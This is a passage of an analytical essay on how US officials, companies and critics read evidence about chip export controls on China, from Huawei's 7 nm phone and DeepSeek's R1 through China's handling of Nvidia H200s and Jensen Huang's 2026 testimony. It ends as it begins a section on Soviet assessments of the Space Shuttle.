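Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department ran the export controls, was visiting China. SMIC had made the phone's main processor on a 7 nm process, although the Trump administration had tried to stop the company at 10 nm and the Biden administration to push it back further.

Chinese state media said that "extreme suppression by the US has failed". They would have had reason to write this even if the controls were hurting China badly, so their editorials were weak evidence. The phone itself was much better evidence because anyone could buy one and take it apart, which made its processor an index of what SMIC could manufacture.

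That September, Raimondo told a House committee that her department had no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips at scale. In April 2024 she went further, saying on CBS's *60 Minutes* that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working. Scale and quality both matter, since a country needs many good chips to compete in AI. But her government's stated aim in 2022 had been to lower the level of technology that SMIC could reach, and by that standard SMIC had advanced. Raimondo was defending her own department's policy with tests that were easier to pass. This is a reason to suspect that her reading was self-serving, though she may have sincerely thought the tests were the right ones.

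Those who said the controls had failed also overstated their case, at least about the rules of October 2022. CSIS notes that SMIC was selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and perhaps a year earlier. SMIC had been developing the process it used for the phone's chip since at least early 2020. It could buy most of the machines legally, because the Trump administration had blocked only equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips, and nearly all such equipment can also make older chips. The phone was therefore strong evidence that the 2020 rules had failed, but weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules, which were less than eleven months old when the phone came out.

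The launch date may have been a deliberate message. If Huawei had been equally likely to launch on any day in a three-month period, the chance of the launch falling during Raimondo's four-day visit would have been about 4 per cent. If someone in China wanted to embarrass her, the chance might have been 80 per cent. An observer who began with a 20 per cent suspicion of deliberate timing should have ended up just over 80 per cent sure. But a government would have had as much reason to send the message whether its chipmakers were struggling or thriving, so the date was almost no evidence about the chips.

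### Yield, volume and the next generation

Few of the people arguing about the phone wrote down what they expected to happen next, but their readings imply different predictions. Yield is the share of working chips on a wafer, the silicon disc that factories cut into chips.

| | If the controls had failed | If the controls were working |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Rises towards the level of foreign factories | Stays low, so each working chip is expensive |
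| Volume | Tens of millions of phone chips, then millions of AI chips | Enough for some phones, but few AI chips |
| Later generations | SMIC moves to 5 nm and beyond without much delay | SMIC stays at or near 7 nm |

Allen (2025) reported in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House committee, that SMIC expected to reach a large volume, 50,000 7 nm wafers a month, by the end of 2025. Allen's industry sources said SMIC had lacked American tools for steps such as etching and inspection, and bought them from two other Chinese companies. Those companies had acquired the tools legally after telling the American sellers they would make only older chips. SMIC was therefore expanding by getting around the controls, and China still depended on American equipment.

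A factory that can make phone chips in bulk may still struggle with AI chips, because they are much larger. Suppose each square centimetre of a wafer has an 80 per cent chance of being free of defects. About 80 per cent of phone processors, which measure about one square centimetre, would then work. Only about 26 per cent of AI chips six times as large would work (0.8 to the sixth power), unless they were designed so that faulty parts could be switched off.

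Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary in the second Trump administration, told Congress that Huawei would produce only 200,000 in 2025. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) compares this with the roughly one million downgraded Nvidia chips that China reportedly imported legally in 2024. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 1.9 million Huawei AI chips for 2024 and 2025 together, an average of 950,000 a year, or nearly five times Lutnick's figure. Lutnick, like Raimondo, ran the department responsible for the controls and had an interest in a low number. Differences in counting may also explain part of the gap, because a shell company had obtained more than two million chips from TSMC for Huawei, and some of these may appear in one estimate but not the other.

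The controls look more effective against later generations of chips. In early 2025, SMIC was still trying to mass-produce 5 nm chips without EUV machines, years after TSMC had begun making 5 nm chips at scale. Huawei's 2022 AI chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, according to RAND, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. But by 2026, Chinese chips had improved enough to matter. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that DeepSeek worked with Huawei to make its V4 model run on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, though several sources suggest a mixture of Nvidia's and Huawei's.

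Nobody outside SMIC has a reliable figure for SMIC's yield. The critics were right that the company would make 7 nm chips in quantity, and Raimondo was too optimistic when she doubted it could. The export controls did much more to hold back China's AI chips, at least until 2025.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day.

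Much of the alarm was about a training cost of $5.6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model on which it had built R1. DeepSeek had used Nvidia H800s for 2,788,000 chip-hours, and it assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This was the cost of one successful training run. It excluded hundreds of earlier experiments, the further training that produced R1, and the cost of running the model for users. DeepSeek had said clearly what the figure covered, so those who took it for the full cost of catching up misread it. High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

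Even the $5.6 million was less surprising than it looked. In the RAND article, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim wrote that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that hardware performance per dollar doubled every two years. If a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $100 million to train when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, these trends should have cut the cost to about $9 million by December 2024. Over those 21 months, better algorithms should have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 6.2, and better hardware should have reduced its price by a factor of about 1.8. DeepSeek's cost was somewhat lower than $9 million, though the comparison depends heavily on the assumed $100 million.

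Observers could predict from the trend that someone would train such a model cheaply, but not who. CSIS thought the real surprise was that a Chinese laboratory had done it, with a team educated almost entirely in China.

### Three lessons from one release

Critics argued that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the rules "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, and described the newest ones as particularly onerous. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, wrote that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation by limiting access to chips. Some commentators concluded that Washington should lift the controls.

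Good evidence supported part of this argument. Many of DeepSeek's methods were well suited to chips with slow links, which is also the best evidence that it used H800s, so the controls had influenced its research. But American laboratories were working on efficiency too, because it let them train better models with the chips they had. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better AI, small companies with few chips would be leading the field. To show that the controls had backfired, critics needed evidence that DeepSeek would have done worse with more and better chips, which R1 could not provide.

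Lin and Heim drew the opposite lesson, that the government should tighten the controls and revise them faster. DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that were legal in China until October 2023, so its success showed that the first rules had gaps, not that controls could never work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* took the same side. So did Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who had called for stronger controls in the *Wall Street Journal* two weeks before R1 came out. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei's position suited his company, but he hadn't adopted it in response to R1.

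The weakness of this second argument is that its supporters can reuse it after every Chinese success by blaming whichever gap in the controls remained open. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was asking for tighter controls because Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) held that a black market in chips "proves that export controls bite, not that they fail". Smuggling at high prices does suggest that buyers can't get what they want legally. But unless supporters of the controls say how much smuggling would count as failure, their reading is reversible, because they could also have cited an absence of smuggling as success.

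President Trump used the release to urge American companies on, calling it a "wake-up call" and saying the country had to be "laser-focused" on winning (Turkel, *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*). He too had made up his mind beforehand. Six days earlier, he and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The news agency AFP compared the release to Sputnik in *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs* (Hotham, 2025). Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon soon announced plans to raise their combined spending on chips and data centres by nearly 50 per cent in 2025, from an already record level.

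DeepSeek had obtained many of its chips before the US export rules of October 2023 existed, so a strong Chinese model was likely in January 2025 whether or not those rules would eventually work. The release of R1 was therefore almost no evidence about the rules' effectiveness. Supporters and critics of the rules could reasonably keep their opinions, but they were wrong to present R1 as new proof.

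### The chief executive's complaint

CSIS reports that in July 2024, six months before the release of R1, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that his company had never been short of money and that its real difficulty was the ban on advanced chips. Supporters of the export controls have quoted this ever since as an admission from the other side.

Liang could have had other reasons for his remark. A chief executive who complains of a chip shortage may hope that his government will find him more, and his results look more impressive if people think he had few chips. Nearly every AI company says it is short of chips. Larry Ellison of Oracle said he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive over dinner to take more of their money, and OpenAI had to limit the use of one of its models in early 2025 because it lacked chips. A Chinese company would probably have complained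 of a shortage even without the controls.

Liang's remark is more credible than an ordinary protest for several reasons. He blamed the bans specifically and said money could not solve the problem. He spoke before DeepSeek became famous, so he wasn't responding to the later American argument about R1. He also contradicted the state media's line that the controls had failed, and a Chinese executive gains little by doing that. If a company hurt by the bans was two or three times as likely to say this as one that was not, someone who started out 50 per cent confident that the bans were hurting DeepSeek should have become 67 to 75 per cent confident.

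DeepSeek's behaviour after the release also suggests that it was short of computing power. It had outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing power was far more likely. Turning away customers is costly, so it is better evidence of a shortage than a statement in an interview.

Other Chinese executives were more optimistic. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried about the supply of advanced chips. He had an obvious reason to reassure Xi, since the government had put Huawei at the centre of its drive for self-reliance.

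Liang's complaint suggests that DeepSeek would have progressed faster with more chips. It doesn't show whether the controls kept Chinese models far behind, the question people usually use it to settle. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality, though they might have made it harder to serve large numbers of users.

### The gap in late 2026

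On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public American model scored 368.

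The lag depends on the day one measures it. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and grew by a day each day after that. It will shrink only when someone releases a better open model. Anyone can therefore get the gap they want by choosing the date, measuring just after a Chinese release for a small gap or waiting for a larger one.

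Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models could complete. Both figures only approximate China's lag, because some open models are American and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed.

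The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek said its V4 model trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American government's testing centre put V4 about eight months behind. Each side's figure favoured its own country, but the government's use of private tests could explain the difference without any bias.

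American policymakers had taken comfort in such estimates until Moonshot announced Kimi K3 that July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline was an exaggeration, since Raschka found that K3 was 95 days behind at its release, but the estimates had also made the American lead look safer than it was.

In early 2025, both RAND and CSIS argued that the controls would have more effect later. So far the gap in Raschka's index has narrowed instead, from 130 days when R1 came out to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Three releases are a small sample, and if chips were as scarce as Liang said, the gap would probably have narrowed faster without the controls. Still, anyone who expected the controls to steadily widen the gap in public models by late 2026 was wrong.

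Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, makes the result harder to interpret. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and the answers of American models. A small gap between Chinese and American models could mean that chip controls have failed, or that Chinese companies are making up for a real chip shortage by copying American models.

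Late 2026 may provide a better test, because American companies have made distillation harder while the government has restricted rented chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned release date for its new flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. It also reported that Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, who may want sympathy or looser rules, but a missed release is harder to fake than a complaint.

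## China's refusal of Nvidia chips, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying AI chips that Washington was willing to sell them. American officials now had to explain a government's policy rather than a company's product, such as Huawei's phone or DeepSeek's model. Observers offered at least five explanations, and several suited the people who offered them.

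### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, keeping it weak enough to comply with the export rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale there anyway by requiring a licence. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, note that the halt came without warning and exposed Chinese companies that had built their AI systems around the chip. The administration reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough of them to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

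Before the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20. Nvidia denied there were any. In August the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how China could trust the company without convincing proof of security. The *Financial Times* reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20. In September it reported that they had told some companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

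On 8 December 2025 President Trump offered approved Chinese customers a much better chip, the H200, on condition that the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In January his administration also required an independent laboratory to test the chips and barred Nvidia from selling China more than half as many as it sold to American customers. According to news reports that month, Chinese customs had told its agents not to let the H200 in. Yet Wang and Delach write that Beijing also authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, though the companies had not yet ordered them.

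On 24 February an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). This was weaker evidence of a Chinese boycott than it looked, though many people took it as proof. The State Department had been holding up licences since early February while it pressed for tighter terms, so there would have been few sales that month even if Beijing had wanted the chips badly.

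Sales began in the summer. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called the number shipped "trivial". By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington would let each of them buy, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Sales then picked up. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives Nvidia's licensed sales to China as $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was close to the rate analysts had estimated the previous December, when they predicted that China would buy about $10 billion worth a year if it accepted the chip.

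In early November two people familiar with the matter described a much larger stock of about 600,000 H200s, held in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approval (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the prices of a year earlier, $2.4 billion would have bought between 65,000 and 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

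On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. Once Nvidia had stopped shipping, the lack of sales was no longer evidence of what Beijing wanted.

The new American rules on rented chips took effect two days later. They required a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gave Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the government also required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The firm adds that data centres already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence.

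### Five explanations and what each predicts

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence" and had worked out that the Americans meant to take market share from Huawei. Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, suggested in January that Beijing was holding out for larger concessions. China's internet regulator and state media cited security, warning that Washington might be able to track foreign chips or switch them off. The *Financial Times* had reported in August 2025 that some Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo said in June 2026 that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its armed forces, and other observers argued the same of the country as a whole.

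All five predict some reluctance to buy, so the reluctance can't decide between them. They differ in what else should happen.

| Explanation | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| China wants independence | Officials subsidise Chinese chipmakers and restrict foreign chips most where Chinese ones are good enough, even if companies run short |
| It is bargaining | Officials ask for something specific, and imports jump when Washington grants it |
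| It fears tracking or shutdown | The most sensitive users, above all the armed forces, avoid Nvidia chips |
| It was insulted | The refusal begins soon after the insult and fades |
| It has enough chips | Companies do not queue, pay extra or rent chips abroad |

### Whether China had enough chips

China showed several signs of a chip shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Chinese companies got roughly 30 per cent of their AI computing power from data centres overseas. In October, according to Reuters, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that the export rules allowed, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

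Prices supported the same conclusion. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. A tripled price is close to an index in Jervis's sense, although the figure comes from one person's account of asking prices. The American ban does not explain the whole increase, because the price tripled after Washington began to allow H200 sales, while Beijing was keeping most of the chips out.

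The November rules produced more complaints. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors that reduced access to computing power "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its plans for data centres. Like DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, they may have had other reasons to complain. But they were speaking on earnings calls, where bad news tends to lower the share price, and bankers were pausing a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. The executives' complaints and the paused loan are better evidence than a protest from the foreign ministry.

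Domestic production had still grown a great deal. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make millions of AI chips in 2026, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), whereas the Commerce Department had forecast no more than 200,000 for 2025. The growth left a gap in supply, because Nvidia had provided 55 per cent of China's AI chips in 2025.

Smugglers filled part of the gap. The *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher total, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including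 its share of the cooling and networking.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from customs records. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where a server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese only in the Chinese figures. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. The servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia appear to be AI servers rather than ordinary ones, because they cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. The method is sensible, though it can't separate smuggled servers from any licensed ones that took the same route. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the estimate and has argued for years that smuggling is widespread.

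So China did not have enough chips, but it had enough from other sources for Beijing to refuse Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that by the end of 2026 Chinese companies would be able to rent the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100s abroad. If that was 30 per cent of their computing power, the total was equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would then have added about 18 per cent, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Beijing gave up a useful amount of computing power by keeping them out, but the loss was not decisive while its companies could still rent chips in Malaysia.

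### What the state wanted and what the companies wanted

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent wanted as many Nvidia chips as they could get, while the Chinese government wanted them to have some, under conditions it set. Saying that "China" refused the chips treats the companies and the government as one group.

In July 2026, according to *The Information*, Chinese officials told leading companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models for users). Regulators also let companies send H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border, but kept most of those chips from entering the mainland. Earlier in the year, Beijing had considered requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order.

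This is rationing, and it closely fits the independence explanation. Chinese companies needed Nvidia's chips most for training. Inference is easier to move to other hardware, and it gives Huawei and its competitors a large market in which to improve. A government that only wanted to insult or punish the Americans in return would have had no reason to treat training and inference differently.

Writers in Chinese publications had argued over the same trade-off. Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University writing for its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), surveyed official media and commentary close to policymakers. Writers who favoured buying said a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle to Chinese AI. *Securities Times*, for instance, reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to demanding training work.

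Writers who opposed buying the chips argued that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20, and that the chips might not be secure. They also argued that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when those companies needed them, and that developers who wrote programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, would find it expensive to switch to Huawei's equivalent later. Lutnick's plan was to create the dependence that this last argument warned about. Sacks thought Beijing had figured the plan out, but Lutnick had explained it on television five months earlier.

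Official newspapers would probably have praised self-reliance even if the government had been trying to bargain, so the articles are only modest evidence of its motives. The private instructions to companies are stronger evidence, because they burdened those companies and because the other explanations don't account for why the instructions would treat training and inference differently. The government was also considering up to $70 billion in support for China's chipmakers.

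The remaining explanations fit the evidence less well. Insult could explain why the regulator summoned Nvidia when it did, in the summer of 2025 and within weeks of Lutnick's interview, but not why rationing was still in force 16 months later. Fear of tracking may have kept Nvidia chips out of some critical systems, but it can't have been the main reason for the refusal, because the armed forces, which had the most to lose from a remote shutdown, were still asking suppliers for Nvidia chips in 2025.

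It is harder to rule out that China was bargaining. China shunned the H20, and within months Washington offered the better H200, as a bargainer would hope. But Washington might have made this offer without any Chinese refusal, since Nvidia had been lobbying to sell China an even better chip and some American officials regarded the H200 as a compromise with the company. A government can also want independence and still use its reluctance to get better terms. Storing chips in Hong Kong would suit both purposes, since officials could release them in days.

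The November rules have made Beijing's handling of those 600,000 H200s a useful test of its motives. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented computing power, keeping the chips out will do China much more harm. A government determined to protect Huawei might still do it, but one that was mainly bargaining, or that refused because refusing did little harm, should let the chips in. In late November Beijing was still withholding approval, though it had had only a few days to react. The three million weaker cards are another test, because a government serious about independence should not let its companies spend $35 billion on them.

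### Whether Sacks changed his mind

Sacks had backed the H200 decision, so in his December 2025 interview he seems to be accepting bad news about his own policy. TTNews' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reprints Bloomberg's account of the interview. He was quick to say that the plan might not work, when Beijing had neither accepted nor rejected the chip in public. His only stated evidence was a news article he didn't identify. He deserves some credit for revising his forecast of what China would do.

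He did not change his opinion of the policy. He said the administration had calculated that selling "lagging" chips would take market share from Huawei, and that China was refusing them because it understood this. By that reasoning, the policy looked sound whether China bought the chips, which would show the plan working, or refused them out of fear that it would work. The refusal also gave him an answer to critics who said the H200 would strengthen China's armed forces, since it couldn't do so if China didn't buy it. Kessler's word "trivial" was just as convenient for an administration that had approved the sales.

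A fuller revision would have included the point that if the Chinese government controls imports, it will tend to admit foreign chips when they help China more than they hurt Huawei, and to block the rest. An American plan to weaken Huawei with exports can't easily succeed when Beijing chooses which exports to accept. Beijing made this kind of selection in its July 2026 instructions to companies. Sacks had seen the fact that undermined the plan, but he used it to explain why the plan had been good. His explanation of Chinese behaviour was still the best of the five.

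### The army's shopping list

In June 2026 Americans argued instead about how eager China was to get the chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of more than 3,800 procurement records from Chinese military and government bodies, covering 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records named a specific AI chip, and 177 named Nvidia's A100, which Washington had banned from sale to China in October 2022. The units seeking such chips included ones that simulate nuclear explosions and carry out cyberattacks.

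John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said the findings showed why the United States needed export controls. Rizzo, speaking for Nvidia, drew the opposite conclusion. He said that advanced AI systems use 100,000 chips or more, and that the army's requests for far fewer suggested it was relying at least partly on Chinese suppliers.

Moolenaar's argument is sound if it is about the purpose of the controls, since the records show that the army wanted the chips. The records are much weaker evidence about whether the controls work. An army would issue tenders for banned chips whether it could get them easily or was struggling to find any. If the requests had stopped, a supporter of the controls could have said that the controls had deterred the army.

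Rizzo's comparison was poor. Companies need 100,000 chips to train a leading general-purpose model, but in January 2024 one military cyber unit wanted four servers of A100s, partly to crack passwords. The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 machines, or fewer than 4,000 chips if each machine held eight. Small orders could mean that the army had plenty of Huawei chips, or that a particular job needed only a few Nvidia chips.

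John Costello's study has evidence that bears more directly on whether the controls work. After the restrictions of 2022 and 2023, some tenders from a leading military computing institute failed, and it had to reissue them in another form. Costello estimated that the army took about a year to adapt, using new kinds of suppliers and lower specifications. This suggests that the controls caused delay and expense but did not cut the army off. Measuring the delay would require comparing the share of tenders that failed before October 2022 with the share that failed afterwards. Costello went too far when he said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, because the records show only that suppliers agreed to deliver chips.

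The argument resumed in November, when AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reported a purchase made in October. A week later, a commission that advises Congress said China's army was seeking Nvidia chips because Chinese processors still lagged, and that export controls were keeping the army behind (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

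### Arguments that survive either behaviour

In 1977, American supporters and opponents of selling the Soviet Union a Cyber 76 computer could both cite Moscow's eagerness to have it. Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips also led Americans to opposite conclusions. Lutnick saw it as a chance to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while Moolenaar saw it as a reason to keep the chips from them. China's refusal of the chips could also support either side. Sacks thought it showed that American chips threatened Huawei, which was a reason to keep offering them. An opponent could reply that the US should stop, because a country that refuses to become dependent will buy only what it needs to catch up.

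Nvidia used both Chinese demand and Chinese refusal to argue for sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited a Chinese market worth $50 billion a year as a reason to allow them. When Sacks said China was turning the chips down, the company replied that "three years of overbroad export controls" had fuelled America's foreign competitors. Both statements could be true, since a market can be large before its government closes it. But if Nvidia would argue for sales whether or not China was buying, China's purchases can't be what persuaded the company, which would profit from the sales in any case.

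Huawei's sales would be a better measure of the plan's effect than China's reaction. If Lutnick and Sacks were right, Huawei should sell fewer chips when Nvidia is allowed to compete with it than it otherwise would. But SMIC's factories were nearly full and customers were waiting a year, so Huawei could probably have sold everything it made in 2026 whether or not H200s arrived. The plan therefore had little chance of hurting Huawei that year.

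### Nvidia under oath

Nvidia's own reading of the evidence came under scrutiny at the end of 2026, when Congress wanted to know whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China. On 1 December, two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for about 12 hours.

Huang had said for years that he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. That belief was useful to a company asking to sell more chips abroad. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat who took part in the interview, said Huang conceded in it that some chips had gone to China. Huang maintained that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that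 the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

Huang's interests had not changed, so his concession is more believable than his denials were. By then he was under oath and the evidence of smuggling was harder to dismiss. This fits Kunda's finding that people give up a convenient belief when they can no longer make a respectable case for it. The concession doesn't show whether he had believed his denials. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Huang's lack of knowledge "willful blindness". That would be an extreme form of motivated inference, because it means avoiding the evidence altogether.

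The government had its own reasons to be vague about what it had known. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports Nvidia's claim that the Commerce Department never sent it the formal letter that would have required a licence for sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company voluntarily in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its Megaspeed sales records. The more suspicions the department had kept to itself, the stronger Nvidia's defence would be and the weaker the position of Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the export controls, announced the November rules, it credited them to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

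Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for a list of every such letter it had issued since January 2025. Dated letters would be better evidence than anyone's recollection. When Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December, Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

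Huang still argued in his written statement to the House that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei gain scale (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). That may be right, and the evidence of smuggling does not refute it. But Beijing had spent much of the year shutting those suppliers out itself, and Huawei was gaining scale while Washington was willing to let Nvidia compete.

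## How Moscow and Beijing have read American technology

Soviet and Chinese officials have drawn the same kinds of conclusions about American technology. They usually had more information than the Americans did, because Washington publishes budgets, hearings and technical requirements. But they still had to decide how much of it to believe, and in the mid-1970s Soviet scientists did not believe the official case for the Space Shuttle.

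President Nixon approved the Shuttle, a reusable spaceplane, in January 1972. NASA, the American civilian space agency, said it would make launches much cheaper and planned 60 flights a year. The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* quotes the reaction of Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet space research institute. He said American rockets had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit, and now the Americans wanted to launch 1,770 tons and bring back 820 tons annually. His institute calculated that the Shuttle would save no money, and he concluded that it "clearly had a focused military goal".

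The institute was right about the Shuttle's costs. The Shuttle flew more than 130 missions in about 30 years, fewer than five a year, and never became cheap. Mozzhorin's conclusion about the Shuttle's purpose was much less well supported.

### From poor economics to a bomb on Moscow

In March 1976, the mathematicians Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze made the most detailed case against the Shuttle. They worked at Moscow's Institute of Applied Mathematics under Mstislav Keldysh, who had been one of the most powerful figures in Soviet space research. Their study compared the Shuttle with ordinary rockets at each stage of a flight, according to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*.

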